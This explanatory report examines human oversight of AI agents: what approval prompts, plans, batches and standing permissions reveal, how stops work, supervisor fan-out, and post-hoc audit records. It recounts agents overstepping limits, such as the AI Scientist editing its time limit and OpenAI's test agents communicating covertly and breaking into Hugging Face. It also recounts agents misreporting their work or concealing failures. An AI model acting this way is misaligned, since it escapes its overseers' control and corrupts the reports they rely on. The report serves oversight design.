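| What she approves | Mistakes she can see | Mistakes she can't see |
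|---|---|---|
| A single action | A wrong target or input, if she can read the command | The purpose of the sequence, and harm that builds up over many small steps |
| A plan | A wrong goal, or a step that is missing or unwanted | A wrong parameter, and any later departure from the plan |
| A batch of changes, shown before and after | Wrong items and wrong contents among the changes listed | Changes outside the area compared, and leaks, because reading a file doesn't change it |
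| A standing permission | A kind of action she never wants | The details of every future case |
| A finished result | A wrong or incomplete outcome, if she can recognise one | Side effects along the way, and assumptions that left no trace in the result |

According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the dominant arrangement is for current agents to run a task from start to finish before the user inspects and approves the result. She can veto the result only if the agent has worked on a copy and nothing takes effect until she accepts it. Otherwise, she is reviewing actions that have already taken effect.

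Programmers call a before-and-after comparison a "diff", which marks the lines that changed in each file. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through an online account.

### The storage job at three granularities

Suppose the storage agent treats a folder as unused if nobody has changed a file in it for a year. Six of its 400 folders hold price lists and templates that staff open every week but never edit. The administrator's chance of finding those six depends on what the harness requires her to approve.

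If she approves each deletion separately, she gets 400 requests, each with a folder's location and the agent's note that the folder is unused. She can save a folder whose name she recognises, but none of the requests shows what the whole job will do. If 40 of the deletions together removed the legal department's whole archive, she would see 40 separate old folders, possibly spread over the entire session. She also wouldn't learn from a deletion request that the agent will email the owner next.

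If she approves a plan, she gets one request: find unused folders, delete them, and email each owner right after. She knows about the emails before they are sent, so she can tell the agent to hold them for a day, while the company can still restore the folders. But the plan doesn't name any folders, because the agent hasn't searched yet, and she can't see the faulty rule behind the word "unused". If the plan said "no file changed for 12 months", she might think of the price lists.

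If she approves a batch, the agent searches first and the harness shows her all 400 folders in a table. Suppose the table includes the date when anyone last opened each folder, taken from the storage system. She sorts by that column, finds six recent dates at the top, and checks those folders in 90 seconds. She removes them from the list and approves the other 394.

The batch works well here because one column exposes the mistake. Without that column, she would have to check 400 names one at a time. The column would be useless if a nightly backup program opened every folder, making them all look recently used. If the harness accepts only a yes or no for the whole batch, she has to refuse 394 good deletions to save six folders. For this job, the company could sensibly ask her to approve the plan first and then the batch, which adds perhaps a minute and lets her correct both the order of the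 emails and the choice of folders.

### Reading the approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more often. It published the figures in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

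The two rates alone don't show that people catch more errors in plans, because neither measures the share of bad requests that people refuse. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous commands. At a 97% approval rate, people refuse 30 prompts, which could include all 10 dangerous commands or none. Similarly, if 5 out of 100 plans contained a serious mistake, users could reject 39 plans for other reasons and approve all 5.

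Rejecting a plan is also a normal way of working on it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described repeatedly sending plans back to add detail. One recalled asking an agent, "why do you think we need two classes?" Such a question may improve a plan that had nothing wrong with it. If every job ends with one approved plan, a 39% rejection rate means about two rejected plans for every three jobs, which could be ordinary revision.

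The requests differ in other ways too. The 97% figure excludes read-only commands that never need approval and commands that users' standing permissions allow. Some of the remaining commands carry out a plan that the user has already accepted. Refusing a command halfway through also interrupts the agent's work, whereas rejecting a plan doesn't, because the agent hasn't started.

To compare the two kinds of review, a researcher would have to plant known errors in both plans and commands and count how many people refused them. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers but reports no equivalent test for plans. Its figures are better evidence that people negotiate over plans and try to get past command prompts than of which review catches more errors.

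### A sensible plan can make a wrong result look right

Dhanorkar and colleagues report that 5 of the 17 developers they studied also rely on the plan after the agent has finished. These developers treat it as a faithful account of what the agent did, and judge the quality of the work by how good the plan looks. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 regularly used coding agents, so the study doesn't show how common the habit is among other developers.

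Their interviews also show why it is risky. One developer said that an agent may make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Another gave the example of a high-level plan for a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may follow the plan by writing code for exactly that trip, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people spot such errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows the user a plan, a log of each action and screenshots.

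In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any point. Together with the agent, they completed 31 attempts at the set tasks and got 16 wrong. One task was to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

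The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The checklist took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task against six and a half for the others. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

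For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and compared the result with the original display. Each of 12 new participants judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% correctly with the original display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers under each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

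They did find errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 against 3.6. The researchers had written the checklist by hand to follow the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

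All three studies mostly involved looking things up, and the last two tested only finished results. They don't show how well people judge a plan before the work starts. But they suggest that a tidier account of the agent's work helps little if it repeats the agent's mistakes.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

A person asked to approve single actions often can't tell what she is approving. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, mostly from the issue pages of software projects and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels. They counted 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had caused no visible harm.

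User approval was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting some programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to decide. A few reports involved both.

One of their examples comes from OpenAI's Codex. The user asks it to replace the word "hello" in a file called `foo`, which sits one level above the project directory. Codex asks for approval by displaying a shell script that checks whether the file exists, edits it, and searches it for the old and new words. The user has to work out from the code that the script will change one word in `/home/user/foo`. One of the possible answers also tells Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, so a user who chooses it to get one word changed also waives approval for later edits she hasn't seen.

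Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever the file contains. Similarly, a user who approves a command to build a program may also run a malicious script hidden in a component that the program depends on. The script could read her login keys, and she couldn't detect it by reading the command.

People are more likely to report an agent that destroyed their files than one that asked a clear question and worked properly. The 31 cases therefore show how a prompt can fail, but not how often prompts fail or how many of the losses better prompts would have prevented.

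Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent run a command first and asking the user about its effects afterwards. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a separate area. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either keeps or discards the changes. The user's own files stay unchanged until then, so this is a real approval step for a batch. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive locations.

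In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the harmful changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Across 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. But the user still has to spot any harmful change in the final list of files, which won't include an email the agent has already sent.

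YoloFS also covers more than the usual diff. Version control, the software programmers use to record changes, tracks only selected files within a project. It misses files elsewhere on the computer and files the programmer has told it to ignore, which often contain passwords. In the sample, 42% of the incidents and attacks whose reach was known involved harm outside the project, which a reviewer could miss even after reading every line of the diff.

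### What practitioners look at in a request

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they skim them. Some said they look mainly at one detail, such as the file named in the request (32%) or the command or title (25%), and 21% said they approve by default.

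Just over three-quarters of respondents check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when they didn't expect the request. About two-thirds are less willing to approve an action that doesn't fit the task. One interviewee, asked to approve deleting an entire C drive, wanted to know why, and prefers to make justified deletions personally.

Almost all respondents (98%) were more comfortable with read-only access. Read-only access protects against accidental deletion but not against leaks, since an agent that reads a password may pass it on. The same people might refuse to let an agent read a file if they knew it held sensitive data, because 62% said they would never give an agent access to such data. A request to read `config.env` should therefore show that the file contains passwords.

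The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people may overstate how carefully they read. Their answers are consistent with the high approval rates in Claude Code, which Anthropic had earlier put at 93%, because someone can read every request and still find nearly all harmless. The survey also suggests where to put the important facts, since many people look first at the target and the type of action, then at whether the request makes sense for the job.

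### How far standing permissions reach

Users who tire of prompts can give an agent permission in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command, so Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent.

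Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who writes a rule lets the agent do almost anything the user's own account can do. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

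A well-chosen rule might still protect people better than asking them about every action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For a third group, an automated check selected which actions to refer to the person.

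The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who were asked about every action blocked 60%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the other group. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had explicitly approved 133.

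Part of the gap between 67% and 40% may be because the strictest people chose "never" and so didn't see some of the requests. That can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since Yan counted the actions stopped by "never" as blocked. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rules group, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. The purchases were simulated, so they cost participants nothing. The result is a reason to doubt that rules help by default, but it doesn't explain why people who had written rules approved more.

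Part of the difficulty was that the categories were too broad. "Delete something" covered both a deletion the task required and the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which it didn't. "Never" would block both, "allow" would permit both, and "ask" would leave each decision until the agent reached it. Permissions based on location can also be too broad. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects too, as its permissions allowed.

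A narrower rule for the storage company might let the agent delete up to 50 folders a day from the temporary-files area until the end of the month, provided nobody has opened them for a year. The harness can check every part of that rule against the storage system, and the administrator can estimate the worst outcome before she agrees. The company shouldn't create such a rule automatically just because she has approved 50 similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

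### What an approval request should contain

An approval request should show the person the target, its present state, the exact change, whether anyone can reverse it, the agent's reason, and evidence the agent didn't write.

The prompt must name what the action will actually affect, in words the person recognises. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell interprets that character as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. A prompt showing the full path would have given the user a chance to notice. The prompt should also show the target's current state, so the person can see what they might lose. Anthropic now gives its automated checker a project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and a person making the same decision needs the same information.

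The request should state the exact effect of the action, such as "removes 38 files", and make the command available to anyone who wants it. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating whether an action can be undone and how. The request should also give any time limit on recovery, because "reversible" alone could mislead an administrator about to leave for the weekend.

The agent's reason helps the person judge whether the action fits the task, but the request should label it as the agent's claim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents gave reasons that hadn't driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. In the file-misuse reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The harness should therefore take its evidence directly from the system the action will change. For the food order, that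 evidence would have been the contents of the shopping basket.

Suppose the storage agent wants to delete one of the six folders still in use. A poor request would look like this:

```
The agent wants to run:
    rm -rf "/mnt/share/fin/prc_tmpl"
Reason: removing an unused folder

[Yes]   [Yes, and don't ask again for rm]   [No]
```

A good request for the same action would look like this:

```
Delete this folder?

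CHECK FIRST      Someone opened this folder yesterday at 16:40.
                 (source: storage system)

Target           Finance > Price templates
                 Owner: Maria Silva
Present state    38 files. Last changed 14 months ago.
                 Opened by 5 people this month.
                 (source: storage system)
Exact change     Removes the folder and all 38 files.
Reversible?      Yes, for 24 hours after deletion.
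Agent's reason   "Unused: no file changed in the past year."
                 (source: agent)

[Keep this folder]
[Keep every folder that anyone has opened this year]
[Delete this folder]
```

The first request gives the administrator an abbreviated name and the agent's conclusion. The second gives her a fact that contradicts the conclusion, and the agent's reason shows her how it went wrong. It also lets her reject the faulty rule as well as the single deletion. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting an action and rejecting the rule behind it, after an interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent carry on in another way, without knowing whether it still respected the refusals. Rejecting the rule only works if the harness then enforces that decision for the remaining folders.

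None of these studies tested this format, and the third Magentic-UI experiment gives reason to doubt that more information leads to better decisions. The warning line should therefore appear only when the harness finds a conflict between the agent's claim and the record. A green "verified" mark would be worse than no mark if the harness had merely copied it from the agent. For 400 folders, the same facts can become columns in the batch table, with conflicts at the top.

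Sometimes the harness can't determine the effect in advance, as with `python3 setup.py`. It can run the program on a copy and show what changed, or show that the effect is unknown. For the emails, it already has everything it needs to show, which is the final text, the full list of recipients and a reminder that sending can't be undone.

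## Watching and stopping a running agent

A clear approval request helps the storage administrator only until she approves it. Once the agent is deleting folders, she can only interrupt it. She needs a signal that something is wrong, the freedom to respond to it, a stop control that works, and a safe state for the job to stop in. She also has to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the damage happens.

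A list of deletions scrolling up a screen is a weak signal, because a wrong deletion looks like a right one. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, found a better signal during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked such work with a plot of the fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. The equivalent for the storage job might be a running count of deleted folders that somebody had opened in the past month. The count would come from the storage system and should stay at zero.

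Ryo's plot can't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks right. In another task, the agent had to average the speeds of all the flies but used the speed of a single fly instead. Its answer happened to fall within the accepted range, and the team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

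The team ran its agents and examined the results and logs afterwards rather than watching continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what an expert needs to see than of how well people supervise live. Passi and Singh rely mostly on other research for evidence that live supervision is difficult. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A supervisor reading 250 words a minute would need 29 minutes to read them, and the agents would keep working in the meantime.

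To respond, the supervisor must also be at her desk, not busy with another agent, and allowed to stop the job without first asking her manager.

### What a stop can mean

A button marked "stop" can do several different things, and a person who presses it may not know which:

| What the stop does | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses new requests from the agent | The next deletion | The deletion already under way finishes |
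| Cancels actions in progress | The rest of the current deletion | The folder is left half deleted, and an email that has reached the mail server still goes out |
| Withdraws the agent's credentials | Anything that needs that login, including scripts the agent started earlier | Other jobs that share the login fail, and any other login the agent holds still works |
| Halts sub-agents | Work the agent has handed to them | Any sub-agent missing from the harness's list carries on |

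An agent must not be able to change the mechanism that stops it. Passi and Singh describe a failure in tests of the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent can override a limit set in a file it can edit, so the harness or the operating system has to enforce the limit.

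Stopping an agent can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is raising 500 prices by 5% and the administrator stops it after 200. The price list now mixes old and new prices, and if nothing records which are which, running the job again will raise the first 200 a second time. A database can prevent this by treating all 500 changes as one **transaction**, so either every change takes effect or none does. If she stops the agent partway through, all the old prices remain.

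Deleting a folder and emailing its owner happen in different systems, so no transaction covers both. If the administrator stops the storage agent between the two steps, the folder is gone and its owner hasn't been told. The designer can treat each deletion and its email as a unit and let the agent finish the current unit after an ordinary stop. A separate emergency stop should take effect at once, for cases where finishing the unit would do more harm than leaving it incomplete. With either kind of stop, the harness should record each completed step so that somebody can resume the job or undo it.

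### How many agents one person can supervise

Companies hope that one employee can look after several agents. Robotics researchers have an estimate for this, based on two times. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she needs to put it right. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used them to estimate **fan-out**, the number of similar machines that one person can run at once:

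*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes before it needs attention, and each intervention takes 3 minutes. While one agent works alone, its supervisor has time to deal with four others, so the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or 5. If she needs another 3 minutes each time to work out what the agent has been doing, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out falls to 3.

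Experiments with robots have produced similar numbers. Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in *Fan-out*, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 8, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. Researchers are still revising the formula. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that their new model is more accurate than earlier ones. These figures come from robots, so a company would have to measure both times for its own agents.

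The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the agents need help one after another and leaves the supervisor no spare time. If the five agents needed her at random moments, with the same average times, she would be busy for 80% of the day, according to a standard queueing calculation that assumes exponentially distributed times. Only about three in ten requests would get her attention immediately, and the average wait would be nearly four minutes.

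The estimate does not hold when the alarms sound at the same time. Suppose all five agents receive the same faulty data, and each will do damage four minutes after its alarm sounds. The supervisor takes three minutes to fix each agent, so she would finish the second two minutes too late. She would prevent the damage from only one of the five. Agents are prone to failing together because they often share a model, instructions and tools. One command that halts the whole group would solve the timing problem, but it would also interrupt any agents that were working properly.

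### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within about ten days. The first, on March 23, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both of its crew died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired. Their own communications equipment was still in transit, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

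The Tornado's crew died because people acted on a false classification they had little means of checking. The second shootdown, on April 2, was closer to a failure of supervision. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that Patriot units had by then put their launchers on standby so the system couldn't fire by itself. One battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

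According to that account, nobody had time to interrupt the launch, because the order meant to prepare for a decision removed the last barrier to firing. The crew could have prevented the launch only by changing the mode beforehand. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

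### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had far longer to act on the morning of August 1, 2012. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, defective function. Orders sent to that server would switch the function on.

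Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts or made anyone responsible for reading them, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Staff could have prevented the entire loss by acting on the emails during those 89 minutes.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending a flood of orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too. The screen that tracked the firm's financial position raised no automatic alerts, so it depended on a person watching it. The SEC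 also found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for staff to follow in such an incident.

Stopping the orders did not return Knight to a safe state either. It had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it still had to get out of those positions. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. With losses that large, a rule to cut off the router first and look for the cause afterwards would have been worth having even if many of the alarms were false.

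### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Instead, they communicated through an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, allows a fairly full timeline of what its staff noticed and did:

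| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | During earlier training, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
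| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and added restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
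| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face, recognised the link and stopped the test |

The break-in ran from July 11 to July 13, so OpenAI's staff made the connection a week after it ended. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they learned of the break-in when they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that it had already done so.

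METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files from July 8 to July 13, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Many of the runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR doesn't know. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). No supervisor could have judged those actions one by one. Halting 700 agents separately would have taken nearly six hours, even at 30 seconds each.

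But the decisions that mattered most came earlier and didn't require that kind of speed. On June 27, people at OpenAI investigated an alert and judged it unnecessary to stop the test, though OpenAI apparently could have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of who noticed what relies on OpenAI's own statements.

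Stopping the June test might not have prevented the July attack, which came from runs that OpenAI started later. The restart on July 7 may have mattered more. Responders had closed the weakness they knew about, but their leaders hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating. A stop therefore also needs a condition for restarting, such as explaining how the agents got past their limits and finding out who else has seen the same behaviour.

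OpenAI took nine days to stop everything, and a stop button on the original test would have done only a small part of this. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six computing environments that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked the test from running anywhere. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

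### Whether experienced users keep watch

Most people who supervise agents do so in ordinary settings, such as watching one write software. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code, experienced users gave approval less often and interrupted the agent more often than new users did. Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

The increase nearly doubles the rate but amounts to only four percentage points, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. New users also start with manual approval by default, so some of the shift may come from people changing that setting. Someone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up may also have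 worked differently from the start.

Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen simply because there was less to correct, and a rise may likewise mean that people were attempting harder work.

The length of a turn limits how much time a user who has turned off approvals has to spot a mistake and step in. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people can watch a screen closely for that long.

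People also seem to supervise agents less as the work gets harder. For tool calls made through other companies' software, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high. Claude Code partly makes up for the reduced supervision by pausing to ask for clarification more often as tasks get harder, and it does so more often than users interrupt it. These pauses help when the model is unsure, but they wouldn't have helped the storage company, whose agent was confident that the six folders were unused.

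### Does supervision scale, or only appear to?

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that it matters more whether people can monitor and intervene. One reason is that an administrator who needs 100 minutes to approve 400 deletions one by one can't also approve the work of four more agents, but she might be able to watch all five.

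Passi and Singh reply that a stop button often gives people the appearance of control without the means to exercise it. They criticise OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent at any point. In the systems they observed, builders tended to give users ways to intervene but neglected the knowledge and visibility users need to intervene usefully. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a clear account of what the agent has done. Users then remain formally accountable for work they can't really follow.

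These positions are closer than they sound. Passi and Singh don't want a person to approve every step either, because they accept that an agent would then lose much of its value. They ask the companies that deploy agents to give supervisors time, training and authority. Anthropic recommends that developers give users "trustworthy visibility" into an agent's work. Anthropic and Passi and Singh differ mainly in how far they trust existing arrangements. Anthropic's confidence comes from software, where it notes that people can test and compare the output before releasing it. Passi and Singh studied science, where a result can be numerically right and still rest on an invalid method.

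Other controls besides supervision can also scale. The administrator checked 400 folders in 90 seconds when the harness gave her a sortable table, and a harness that blocks the finance department's folders protects them however many agents are running. Supervision works well for a large number of actions if mistakes are visible and reversible, but poorly when many agents fail together.

A company can find out which situation it is in by running a drill. It gives the agents a harmless fault at an unannounced time, then measures the time until the last sub-agent has stopped and somebody has checked the state of the data. If that takes four minutes, the company shouldn't rely on its supervisor to prevent harm that can happen in less than four minutes.

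## Reviewing actions after they have taken effect

If an agent acts faster than anyone can stop it, people can only deal with the results afterwards. By the time the storage company's administrator opens the log at nine in the morning, the agent has finished all 400 deletions and sent all 400 emails. She can still do four things.

She can reverse some of the actions, because the storage system keeps deleted folders for 24 hours. But restoring a folder can also go wrong. If the finance team found its price templates missing at eight and started rebuilding them under the same names, a careless restore could overwrite an hour's work.

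If she can't reverse an effect, the company may be able to compensate for it. If a salesperson quoted an old price because the current list had disappeared, the company can honour the quote and absorb the loss. She can also work out who was responsible, which might be the person who wrote the permission, the person who approved the job or the supplier. She can change what the agent does next, too. Replacing the condition "no file changed for a year" with "nobody opened it for a year" would protect similar folders the following night.

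None of this recalls an email or shortens the time people spent without their folders before she looked.

### What the record must hold

All of this depends on knowing exactly what the agent did. A usable record of one of the six wrong deletions might look like this:

```
Task          "Delete unused folders and email their owners"
              (storage manager, 1 June, 16:55)
Action        delete_folder("/mnt/share/fin/prc_tmpl")
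              2 June, 02:03:18
Credentials   storage-agent login
State before  38 files, last changed 14 months ago,
              last opened 1 June, 16:40
Result        deleted, recoverable until 3 June, 02:03:18
              (reply from the storage system)
Approval      none required (rule: night clean-up)
Next action   email to Maria Silva, sent 02:03:19
```

The recorded task helps an auditor tell a bad instruction from a good one that the agent misread. The exact inputs identify what to restore, which a summary such as "removed an unused folder" would not. The credentials show who acted, provided the agent has its own login. If it uses an employee's login, the storage system will attribute the deletions to that employee. If somebody approved the action, the record should include their name, the time and what the request showed them. It should also include the folder's state before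 the action, because deleting the folder may also erase the date it was last opened.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a longer chain called "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the agent's inference, decision and action to the effect, with a minimum set of fields for each stage and an entry for every handoff between agents. They present the term as their own working vocabulary, not an established standard. For the storage agent, the chain would add the usage data that led the agent to consider a folder unused.

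The harness has to write the record because it handles the actual request and reply. The agent's own summary can be wrong, so reviewers should check it against the record. Replit's agent, for example, reported that data was lost when it was recoverable. The agent should have no login that can edit the record or the summary.

People can also destroy evidence while repairing the damage. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared software service that its agents had taken over in July 2026, the rebuild cleared the agents' message board. Responders should copy such evidence before they start repairs.

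### How many actions to check

The administrator may not have time to examine all 400 deletions, so she might pick some at random. If *N* is the number of actions, *K* the number that are wrong and *n* the number she checks, the chance that her sample contains at least one wrong action is:

*P = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)*

*C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible samples that contain no wrong action.

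With 6 wrong deletions among 400 and a sample of 20, there are 380 folders outside the sample. The first wrong folder has a 380 in 400 chance of being one of them. If it is, the second has a 379 in 399 chance, and so on:

*P = 1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 × 377/397 × 376/396 × 375/395) ≈ 0.27*

| Folders checked | Time at 15 seconds each | Chance of finding at least one wrong deletion | Average number found |
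|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 minutes | 27% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 12.5 minutes | 55% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 25 minutes | 82% | 1.5 |
| 157 | 39 minutes | 95% | 2.4 |

She needs 157 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong deletion, and 397 for a 95% chance of finding all six. But finding one may be enough, because once she sees that the agent ignored whether anyone had opened the folder, she can search the records for every other folder with the same problem.

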